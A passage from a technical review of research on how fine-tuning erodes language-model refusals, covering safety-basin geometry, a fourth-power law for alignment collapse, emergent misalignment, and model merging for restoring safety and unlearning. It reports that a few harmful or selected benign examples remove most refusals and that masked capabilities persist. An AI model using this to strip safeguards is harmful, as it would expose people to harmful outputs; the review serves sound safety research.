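| Llama 2 7B Chat | 85.3 | 0.2 | 85.2 | 90.2 | 95.4 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 96.7 |

The model with the higher score stayed slightly safer, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and the gap between them is tiny compared with the safety both lost. (Elsewhere the paper gives Vicuna's score as 77.4.) When the researchers mixed 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones, both models kept refusing almost everything.

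*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used VISAGE to study fine-tuning on harmless instructions. The researchers selected 3,000 of 15,000 examples in three ways: at random, by largest gradient, or by gradient closest to the median. They measured the VISAGE score over 100 random directions.

| Training examples | Qwen 2.5 7B, VISAGE | Qwen 2.5 7B, attack success | Llama 3.1 8B, VISAGE | Llama 3.1 8B, attack success |
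|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Gradients near the median | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| Random | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |

Within each model, a lower VISAGE score always goes with a higher attack success rate. Some of this agreement is automatic, because VISAGE is computed from attack success rates averaged around the fine-tuned model.

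The score failed a better test of prediction in this experiment, because its value before fine-tuning did not indicate which model would end up safer. Qwen started with the higher score but was less safe than Llama after all three kinds of training. The researchers set the range of shifts separately for each model, so the two scores may not be comparable. In a longer experiment with four fine-tuning tasks, Qwen was the safer model, with an average attack success rate of 36.7% compared with 44.2% for Llama.

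### How little of a random shift reaches a small subspace

Suppose that safety depends on only $d$ of the $n$ dimensions of weight space. Let $g$ be a random direction of length 1. Its $n$ squared entries add up to 1, and no entry is special, so each has an expected value of $1/n$. We can rotate the axes so that $d$ of them span the sensitive subspace. If $P$ is the projection onto that subspace, then

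$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Pg\rVert^2 = \frac{d}{n}.$$

For $d = 1{,}000$ and $n = 7$ billion, this share is about 1.4 in 10 million. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove that the share is unlikely to differ much from $d/n$ when $d$ is large, so drawing a few more random directions would not help much.

The length of the movement inside the subspace is the square root of that share, or about 0.00038 of the total length. Random noise would have to move the model a distance of about 2,600 to shift it by 1 within the subspace. Training can produce the same shift by moving the model a distance of 1, because it follows the gradient of a loss that may depend directly on those dimensions. The conclusion holds for any $d$ that is tiny compared with $n$, not just the illustrative 1,000.

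Peng and colleagues plotted the path of fine-tuning along the straight line from the initial to the final weights. A random direction is nearly orthogonal to that path, so plotting along one would hardly show the model moving. On their plot, each epoch of harmful training took the model further from its starting point, until it left the safety basin.

Bach and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared training gradients with the direction from the aligned model back to the pretrained one, because the cosine across all the weights was close to zero. They then looked only at the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most in a given part of the model. In one part of Qwen's final layer, the average cosine was 0.119 for the examples with the largest gradients and 0.104 for those in the middle. The difference is small, and they found no difference in the middle layers, but the result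 fits their view that some harmless examples partly reverse alignment training.

### Basins that are wide one way and narrow another

If only a few directions are dangerous, a basin should be much narrower along them. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the basin's width along two directions. The alignment direction runs from the unaligned base model to the aligned chat model, and the harmful direction comes from fine-tuning the chat model on harmful data. The table gives the largest relative shift that each model tolerated before its safety failed.

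| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The danger comes from particular directions that training finds within the space orthogonal to the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues conclude that orthogonal movements are dangerous. This is too broad, because nearly every random direction is almost orthogonal to the alignment direction, and Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate large random shifts.

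Their defence, AsFT, penalizes any movement orthogonal to the alignment direction during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 2 to classify news articles, with up to 20% harmful examples in the training data. On average, AsFT cut the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 21.5% to 4.1% without lowering accuracy on the news task. Penalizing movement along the alignment direction did not help.

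Almost any update is orthogonal to a single direction, so the AsFT penalty also restrains movement in general. A penalty on total weight distance would be a useful control. The paper's closest comparison is probably Lisa, an earlier method that limits how far the weights drift. With Lisa, 14.5% of answers were unsafe.

Chen and colleagues searched directly for the worst direction in versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion weights, testing general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. They also added random noise to study what they call the most-case landscape, and found basins for all four abilities. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as large as the one for general knowledge, so noise strong enough to stop the refusals would also tend to damage the model's other abilities. Peng and colleagues instead saw knowledge decline gradually, perhaps because the two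 groups used different models and ways of adding noise.

The worst-case landscape used the most damaging direction of the same length, found by gradient descent. It had no visible basin, and every ability collapsed at the smallest shift plotted.

Fine-tuning directions gave intermediate results. When Chen and colleagues moved the weights of Qwen 2.5 7B towards those of a version its developer had trained further, the landscape closely resembled the one for random noise. Training on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, gave a narrower basin. Safety collapsed quickly along the direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful examples, while the other abilities remained intact.

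They also report, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of random directions leave Qwen's safety score unchanged under noise of standard deviation 0.01 per weight. Testing 44 random directions without a failure is enough to support such a claim, since $0.9^{44}$ is just below 0.01. But an attacker needs only one unsafe direction, and the claim allows up to a tenth of all directions to be unsafe.

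A theorem in the same paper shows how little noise tolerance guarantees about the worst direction. It applies to a model that adds fresh random noise to its weights before answering. If this noisy model has an average safety score $p$ between 0 and 1, then after fine-tuning moves the weights a distance $D$ in any direction, its score is still at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{D}{\sigma}\right),$$

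where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Chen and colleagues established that Qwen scores at least 0.9 under noise with $\sigma = 0.003$. In a model with 7 billion weights, that noise moves the weights a distance of about 250. But the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 once fine-tuning has moved the weights by $1.28 \times 0.003$, or about 0.004. A single step of Adam in the earlier example moved them about 0.8, roughly 200 times as far. The model's actual score may be higher than the guarantee, which Chen and colleagues describe as loose.

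A wide basin may still help preserve safeguards when people fine-tune a model without intending to remove them. Chen and colleagues pretrained a small GPT-2 model with random noise in its weights, which widened its basin. When they fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions, it lost less of its earlier ability than models pretrained with Adam or SAM.

### How harmless training could reach the sensitive directions

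Harmful training moves a model in the dangerous directions because the attacker's data trains it to comply. Training on mathematics or ordinary instructions sometimes weakens refusals too, which is harder to explain. Springer and colleagues propose that such training starts in a safe direction and then curves towards a dangerous one.

They measure safety by the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal safe responses. Let $\theta^*$ be the aligned weights, and assume that they are already optimal by this measure. For a small change $\Delta\theta$, the loss of safety is then

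$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly small changes to the weights affect the model's predictions on safe responses. The sensitive subspace consists of the $d$ directions in which $F$ is largest, and $P$ projects onto it. Let $g$ and $H$ be the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at $\theta^*$. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

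1. Sensitivity is low-rank. The $d$ largest eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the rest add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. Fine-tuning begins almost orthogonal to the sensitive subspace, so $\lVert Pg\rVert \le \varepsilon$.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path into the subspace, so $\lVert F^{1/2}PHg\rVert \ge \gamma$ for some $\gamma > 0$. They call this curvature coupling.

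Under gradient flow, the weights after a short training time $t$ are

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3).$$

The first term is movement in the initial direction, and the second is the bend.

A model with two weights shows how fine-tuning can start in a harmless direction and still damage safety. Let $x$ be a harmless weight and $y$ a sensitive one, both starting at 0, and let the fine-tuning loss be $-x + xy$. At the start, the gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so training changes only $x$. But the slope for $y$ equals $x$, so as $x$ grows, training begins to change $y$ as well. After a short time $t$, $x \approx t$ and $y \approx -t^2/2$. If the loss of safety is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda y^2$, it is about $\lambda t^4/8$, so training for twice as long makes it about 16 times as large.

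Springer and colleagues generalize this with two theorems. The first gives a lower bound on the damage from moving into the sensitive subspace:

$$\Delta u \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F^{1/2}P\,\Delta\theta\rVert^2 - O(\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^3).$$

The second theorem bounds how fast training moves there:

$$\lVert F^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta^*)\rVert \ge \frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - c\,\varepsilon t - O(t^3),$$

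where $c$ depends on the largest eigenvalue of $F$. Squaring the $t^2$ term gives their fourth-power law, in which the loss of safety grows at least as fast as a multiple of $\gamma^2t^4$.

However, the proof of the law has a gap. The total movement is proportional to $t$ at first, so the error term in the first theorem is of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ for small $t$. If the error were exactly $t^3$ and the main term $t^4/8$, then at $t = 0.1$ the error would be 80 times the main term, and the lower bound would be negative.

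A stronger assumption would justify the exponent, namely that $g^{\top}Fg$ is exactly zero, so the initial direction causes no loss of order $t^2$. The loss of safety is a KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of predictions differ and is never negative. A $t^3$ term would make it negative just before or just after $\theta^*$ on the path, so that term must also be zero. The lowest power left is $t^4$, though its coefficient may differ from the one in the paper and could even be zero.

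Springer and colleagues also account for the possibility that the sensitive subspace rotates as the weights change. In that case, the law holds only if the coupling is stronger than the effect of the rotation. Their claim that the loss of safety is inevitable applies only to models and tasks that meet their conditions.

### Testing the overlap score

The experiments in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* do not measure the fourth-power law. Springer and colleagues tested each model only after training, so their results can't be used to estimate the exponent. They also did not measure the coupling $\gamma$, because that would take too much computation. A direct test would record the loss of safety at many early checkpoints and plot it against training time on logarithmic axes, where the slope should be about 4 while the $t^4$ term dominates. A sudden drop in refusals would not be enough evidence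 for the law, because scoring whole answers can make a gradual change look sudden.

They did test whether sensitivity is low-rank and whether fine-tuning does more harm when it overlaps with the sensitive directions. They estimated $F$ separately for each weight matrix from 100 safe answers, after compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues of the estimate fell off sharply, as the theory requires. But if each answer supplied one gradient, the estimate could have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some of the drop was unavoidable.

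They then used the same method to compress the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix into a vector $z$, and calculated an overlap score, $z^{\top}Fz$. The score is large when fine-tuning has moved the weights far in sensitive directions. Calculating it requires a fine-tuned model but not a safety test.

The researchers trained two small models on seven datasets, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. Another model then rated the trained models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

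| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
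| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was high for openly harmful answers and the bad financial and medical advice, and much lower for the summaries, mathematics and random Alpaca examples. This supports the idea that the direction of an update matters, although training on mathematics left Qwen nearly as harmful as training on some of the high-overlap datasets did.

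The selected Alpaca examples were an exception. Earlier researchers had picked them from an ordinary instruction dataset because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. Full fine-tuning on them made both models much more harmful, but the overlap score did not clearly distinguish the examples from the benign datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that the compression added noise or that the examples were too varied. This is a serious weakness because a warning score would be most useful for data that looks harmless to a human reader.

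The score also did not track harmfulness under LoRA. The researchers suspect that LoRA changes which directions are most important in the weight matrices, so the original Fisher matrix is a less reliable guide. They also suggest that curvature coupling, which the overlap score does not measure, may matter more under LoRA.

The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two LoRA results for Llama were 1.10, below the original 1.11. Those models may not have met the theory's conditions, or the damage may have been too small for the rating to detect.

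### Curvature and volume

Further evidence about sensitive directions comes from emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026) examined the weight changes behind this in Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct. Nadaf used three published misaligned versions of the model to identify eight shared directions in weight space, then compared them with eight random ones.

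Nadaf found that the loss curves like an ordinary minimum along the misaligned directions, rather than being flat enough for the weights to drift along them with almost no increase in loss. Nadaf fitted the rise in loss to a power of the distance moved. The exponent is 2 for an ordinary curved minimum and higher for a flatter one. It was 2.001 for the misaligned directions and 2.002 for the random ones. The method also recovered an exponent of 4 in a planted test case, so it could have detected a flat direction.

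The misaligned directions were more sharply curved than the random ones. Their total curvature was 6.92 times as large, and it was concentrated in the equivalent of 3.55 directions, compared with 7.12 for the random set. This fits the claim that a few sharply curved directions matter most, but the result comes from one model.

Finding the directions did not provide a way to erase the behaviour from the weights. Nadaf tried three kinds of weight edit after training, and the tendency to misbehave remained after each one. Blocking a related subspace in the model's activations during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data.

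Curvature describes one direction at a time, but a measure of basin volume would account for all of them, including flat ones. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its value at the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume falls roughly in proportion to $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ now stands for the local learning coefficient. In simple cases, each direction in which the loss grows as the square of distance adds 1/2 to the coefficient, each in which it grows as the fourth power adds 1/4, and a completely flat direction adds nothing.

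This could reveal a difference that distance and sharpness miss. An example is the toy model with one gate and 100 fact strengths, using a loss that is zero when every output is 0. The masked model's loss stays near zero as long as its gate stays near 0, so its coefficient is 1/2. The erased model's loss stays near zero only if all 100 strengths stay near 0, so its coefficient is 50. Rescaling the gate and strengths changes neither coefficient. But closing the erased model's gate as well lowers its coefficient to 1/2, the same as the masked model's, even though the erased model holds no facts.

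It is unclear whether anyone has measured the local learning coefficient for a safety edit. Nadaf reports a ratio of 9.91 for a related measure based on curvature and volume, but treats it as secondary because the two sets of directions were measured with different settings. A language model would be much harder to measure than the toy model, since nobody can calculate the volume exactly in billions of dimensions. Researchers would also first have to choose a different loss for which the unlearned model is at a minimum, because its prediction loss on the forget set is high.

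### A wide basin around a masked capability

Basin width measures how much noise a model's refusals can tolerate. It does not measure whether the model could still give a harmful answer if it stopped refusing. The toy model makes the difference exact. Count it as refusing while its outputs stay near 0, and add independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. In the original scale, the average squared output is

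$$\sigma^2(1+\sigma^2)$$

for both the masked and the erased model. On average, noise disturbs them equally, so basin width cannot reveal which one still holds the facts.

With a gate of 100 and strengths of 0.01, noise of $\sigma = 0.01$ produces a typical output of about 0.00014 in the masked model and about 1 in the erased model. The masked model now has by far the wider basin, even though it holds every fact. The layer-by-layer scaling that Peng and colleagues use would not help because, as with adaptive sharpness, a layer of zeros would never move, so both basins would be infinitely wide.

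Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) compared the loss landscapes of Llama 3 8B Instruct before and after ordinary fine-tuning in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*. The pattern of curvature differed by only 1.46% on a set of harmful instructions but by 20.37% on general instructions. They conclude that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of weight space without erasing it.

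That conclusion goes beyond the measurement, which shows how well a model predicts harmful text rather than whether it refuses harmful requests. Fine-tuning may also have left that landscape unchanged because the training data contained little similar text. A model that had never received safety training would be a useful comparison. If its landscape looked the same, the similarity would not be evidence that safety behaviour had survived.

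The fine-tuning results from Peng and colleagues are better evidence about the harmful capability itself than the width of the basin is. After training on ten examples, Llama 2 7B Chat stopped refusing about 440 of 520 harmful requests. Ten examples could not have taught it the subject matter of so many answers, so whatever it knew about those subjects must already have been in its weights when it was in the middle of its basin and refusing almost every harmful request.

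## What model merging shows about safety edits

Model merging combines the weights of two or more models into one without further training. Developers use it to give a model several skills at once or to repair damage from fine-tuning. A merge can contain half of a safety edit, or the edit in reverse, and the resulting model often still works. This does not show that the edit is a thin layer over an otherwise unchanged model, because ordinary skills merge in much the same way, and so do some edits that completely delete what fine-tuning added.

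### Averaging weights and adding task vectors

The simplest merge is a weighted average of two models:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Averaging the weights of two models gives a merged model on the straight path between them. If that path has no large loss barrier, the average of two good models is also good. People usually merge models fine-tuned from the same starting weights because such models are less likely to have a large barrier between them.

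Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, work with the change that fine-tuning makes. A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights, and they apply it to a model by simple addition:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau.$$

Adding the task vector to $\theta_0$ with a scale of $\lambda = 1$ gives the fine-tuned model. A scale between 0 and 1 gives a weaker version of it, and a negative scale moves the weights in the opposite direction. Researchers can also add vectors from several tasks.

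Addition takes the model off the straight path. The midpoint between two fine-tuned models is $\theta_0 + \tfrac12(\tau_1+\tau_2)$, while the sum $\theta_0+\tau_1+\tau_2$ is twice as far from the start. A path without a barrier therefore doesn't guarantee that the sum will work. If the loss near $\theta_0$ is roughly quadratic with Hessian $H$, then

$$L(\theta_0+\tau_1+\tau_2) \approx L(\theta_0+\tau_1) + L(\theta_0+\tau_2) - L(\theta_0) + \tau_1^{\top}H\tau_2.$$

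The last term is the interference between the two changes. When it is small, their effects on the loss add up, whether each change masked, erased or added a capability.

### Why subtraction proves little

To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on toxic online comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither figure. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that a model keeps more of its ordinary abilities if the researcher first removes whatever the toxicity vector shares with other task vectors.

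Subtracting an edit's vector reverses the edit however deep it was, because if $\tau = \theta_u - \theta_0$, then $\theta_u - \tau = \theta_0$. Results like these therefore do not establish that a behaviour is a separate component that can be removed or put back. In the toy model with 101 weights, erasing the facts changes each of the 100 strengths by $-1$. Subtracting that change restores every fact, but the facts come from the vector, not from the erased model.

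Averaging an edited model with the original has the same problem. In the toy model, it restores the facts equally well after either edit, because the original supplies the missing strengths in one case and the open gate in the other. Finding the knowledge in the edited model before averaging would be better evidence of masking.

### From a base model to an instruction-tuned one

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, provide some evidence of this kind. They merged the base versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with their instruction-tuned versions at nine mixing weights. They mainly wanted to reduce the overconfidence that instruction tuning causes, but they also tested safety with ToxiGen, a dataset built for detecting hate speech, on which a higher score means a safer model, and WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge. The table also shows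 Gemma's scores for following instructions (IFEval) and solving hard mathematics problems (MATH).

| Share of instruction-tuned weights | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Gemma, IFEval | Gemma, MATH | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 35.5 | 32.4 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
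| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Instruction tuning doubled Gemma's safety score and left its hazardous knowledge almost unchanged. Qwen's hazardous knowledge score fell by only 2.4 points. This is good evidence that instruction tuning did not erase the knowledge, but the first and last rows are enough to show it, and the merged models add little.

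Hazardous knowledge is slightly higher in the middle of the sweep, more likely because merging helped with knowledge questions in general than because it brought out hidden knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a test of ordinary academic knowledge, Gemma's base model scored 42.4%, the instruction-tuned model scored 39.8%, and a merge with a mixing weight of 0.4 scored 44.3%.

The safety score did not rise in proportion to the mixing weight. Qwen's stayed between 58 and 60 up to a weight of 0.9, then jumped to 82.8 at the end. Gemma scored exactly 43.2 as a base model and at the first three mixing weights. A model that gave the same answer to every question would also produce a constant score, so the flat stretch may be the floor of the test rather than a stable level of safety. ToxiGen also doesn't measure refusals. Peng and colleagues counted refusals on the path from Llama 2 7B to its chat version and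 found no such jump near the chat model.

Scaling the change up also has limits. When Hu and colleagues scaled it beyond the instruction-tuned model, the IFEval score fell from 75.4% at a scale of 1.1 to 10.3% at a scale of 2.

### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chat model for a new task often weakens its refusals. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, repaired this by averaging the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, which is equivalent to keeping a fraction $\lambda$ of the task vector. They tried three models on four tasks, with three random seeds for each, and chose $\lambda$ by how well the merged model did the task. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Before fine-tuning, this model gave harmful answers to 0% of the requests in AdvBench and 1.2% of those in HEx-PHI.

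| Task | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, merged | AdvBench, fine-tuned | AdvBench, merged | HEx-PHI, fine-tuned | HEx-PHI, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 67.8% | 69.2% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 12.4% | 6.4% |
| Medical advice | 0.571 | 0.574 | 30.1% | 0.3% | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| Writing code | 74.2% | 75.3% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Using tools | 0.899 | 0.927 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 2.4% |

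*The scores for medical advice and tool use measure similarity to reference answers, with a maximum of 1.*

Merging did not reduce Llama's task performance. It slightly reduced performance for some of the other models, and it did not always fully restore safety. After training on reasoning, Qwen 2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 17.9% of HEx-PHI requests. Merging reduced this to 12.3%, still above the original 9.1%.

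Merging would probably restore refusals even if fine-tuning had destroyed them, because the merged model contains a share of the original weights. Their return therefore doesn't prove that they survived fine-tuning intact. Farn and colleagues also found that merging restored much of Llama's lost ability to follow instructions, so the effect is not specific to safety.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, merge only the layers that seem to have lost their safety. They use LoRA, so fine-tuning produces a separate update $\Delta W_f$ for each layer. To judge a layer, they compare its weights in the aligned and base versions of the model:

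$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}, \qquad C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}, \qquad \rho = \cos(\Delta W_f,\; C\,\Delta W_f).$$

Multiplying by $C$ emphasizes the parts of the update that affect the same outputs as alignment training did. If $\rho$ falls below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the method averages the layer's update with the one from a second model trained on up to 2,500 safety examples. It merged 28 to 34 LoRA layers, depending on the model.

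The table shows results after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Harmfulness is the percentage of unsafe answers to requests from the DirectHarm collection.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, SafeMERGE | Harm, original | Harm, fine-tuned | Harm, SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 |
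| Qwen 2 7B | 58.4 | 70.1 | 72.9 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.6 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 |

The largest loss of accuracy was 0.4 points. Merging every layer with the original chat model lowered accuracy more, from 77.0% to 65.7% for Qwen 2.5. Choosing layers by Euclidean distance instead of $\rho$ was even worse for Llama 3.1, which scored 42.1% and gave unsafe answers to 17.4% of requests.

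Three of the four merged models were safer than the originals. The second model must therefore have contributed some new safety training, so the result can't show how much of the old safety survived. The score $\rho$ is also an odd measure of lost safety because it ignores the sign of an update, so an update that exactly undid alignment training would get the same score as one that repeated it.

### Ordinary skills merge too

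Skills that a model has really learned can merge well, so mergeability is not a sign of masking. Ilharco and colleagues merged skills from eight image-recognition tasks, including traffic signs, satellite photographs and handwritten digits. Adding two task vectors to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave a single model with an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialist models. Adding all eight kept 91.2%. Subtracting a task vector from the largest CLIP model cut average accuracy on the target task from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

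Language models show the same pattern. As Hu and colleagues increased the mixing weight, Gemma's instruction-following and mathematics scores rose more steadily than its safety score. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) added two vectors to Llama 3 8B, one from training on medicine or finance and one from instruction tuning. The merged models were about as safe as the instruction-tuned model and kept nearly all their specialist performance.

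The same method worked for a Qwen model specialized in code, but it made one specialized in mathematics less safe and worse at mathematics. The paper suggests that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. But the mathematics model's weights might have moved further from those of the shared base model, so this failure doesn't show that mathematical ability is deeper than medical or coding ability.

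An edit's size can determine whether it survives a merge. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B to refuse harmful requests and another to grade how harmful a medical request is. They then merged the copies with equal weights, using four methods. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of adversarial requests, compared with 88% for the copy trained to refuse. Grading accuracy fell from 77% to at most 12.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four grades.

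The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so they did not directly oppose each other. But the refusal vector was four to five times as long in every layer, which Choudhary and colleagues think is why refusal dominated after merging. When they cut the refusal training data to match the grading data, grading still failed under three of the four methods. Under the fourth, it recovered to 20.0% and refusals fell to 29.2%. A useful control would be to add half the grading vector alone, since that may be too little for grading even without interference.

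Other evidence suggests that refusal isn't a simple layer. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) moved selected weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They tested the hybrids on up to 30 harmful requests per benchmark that the safety-trained model had refused and the other model had answered. Moving the feed-forward weights, which process each token separately, restored far more refusals than moving the attention weights.

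However, the effects of the separate parts did not add up to the effect of the whole edit. On one benchmark, a Llama model with all the safety-trained weights refused all 30 requests, but a hybrid refused only 4 with just the safety-trained feed-forward weights and none with just the safety-trained attention weights. In five of six searches for the best combination of layers, adding safety-trained layers sometimes reduced refusals. An edit can therefore be easy to reverse as a whole even when its parts depend heavily on one another.

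### Subtraction that deletes data completely

A linear edit can also be a real deletion. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, fine-tune a separate copy of a model on each person's data and add up the task vectors:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_{c}\tau_c.$$

To delete person $u$, they subtract $\tau_u$. What remains is exactly the model they would have built without that person's data.

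Suppose a birthday appears only in that person's data. After the subtraction, the weights would be the same whatever the birthday was, so by Deeb and Roger's definition they hold no information about it. The edited model is also identical to the reference model, so both must relearn the birthday at the same speed. Yet the edit is a single vector, and anyone who kept a copy could add it back.

The guarantee covers only what fine-tuning added. If the birthday was also in the pretraining data, the base model may still contain it. Kuo and colleagues save storage by discarding the individual vectors and retraining them when needed, so the developer must keep the person's data until the deletion request. The retraining must reproduce the original run exactly, with the same random seeds, software and hardware.

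This takes much less compute than retraining, but it reduces accuracy. Deleting 500 people one at a time would take 499 short training runs, while retraining one shared model after every deletion would mean training on about 125,000 people's data in total, counting repeats. But when Kuo and colleagues merged 200 models, each trained on one fictitious author, the merged model answered questions about those authors no better than the pretrained model did.

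Their remedy is to store a mask for each author that marks which weights to use. With the right mask, the merged model gave the correct answers a probability of 99%, although it had seemed to contain none of this knowledge. Much of the knowledge may be in the mask itself rather than hidden in the merged model, since each mask contains one bit for every weight and was made from that author's training. To complete the deletion, the developer must also discard the mask.

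Most models learn from all their data at once, which leaves no separate vector to subtract. *Unmerge* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) estimates one from the model's internal activations. In each layer, the method finds the main directions of activity on the forget set and on the retain set. It then calculates a change that removes as much of fine-tuning's effect along the forget directions as possible, with a penalty for affecting the retain directions. This works for whole categories of images, but not for random individual examples, whose activations have no directions of their own. Whether such an edit is possible depends on how separate the forgotten material is, which is different from how deeply the edit removes it.

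### Combining separately unlearned models

Merging can also combine several unlearning edits. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) merged two language models with complementary strengths to balance forgetting against preserving other knowledge.

In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested merging on image generators from which they removed 12 artistic styles or 12 kinds of object. Unlearning these concepts one after another soon ruined the generator's other images. Unlearning each concept in a separate copy of the original model and then merging the copies preserved other concepts much better, and was the best overall at this among the general remedies they tried.

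Lee and colleagues explain this by saying the unlearned models are "likely to lie in the same loss basin", because all of them started from the same weights. This is an assumption based on Frankle and colleagues, who studied networks trained on the same data, not models trained to forget different things. Lee and colleagues measured curvature near the original and unlearned models by making small random changes to the weights. They found that the loss on retained concepts was very flat close to each model, but this does not show how the loss changes on the paths between models. The good quality of the merged model's images is indirect evidence that the model was not on a large loss barrier.

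They also followed the straight path from the original generator to an unlearned one. For many concepts, the images hardly changed over most of the path, then the concept vanished abruptly. A plain average of 12 unlearned models applies only a twelfth of each edit, so it could easily leave every concept short of the point where it vanishes. And since every blend on this path contains some of the original generator, the nearly unchanged images don't show that the unlearned model still holds the concept.

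### A more useful merging test

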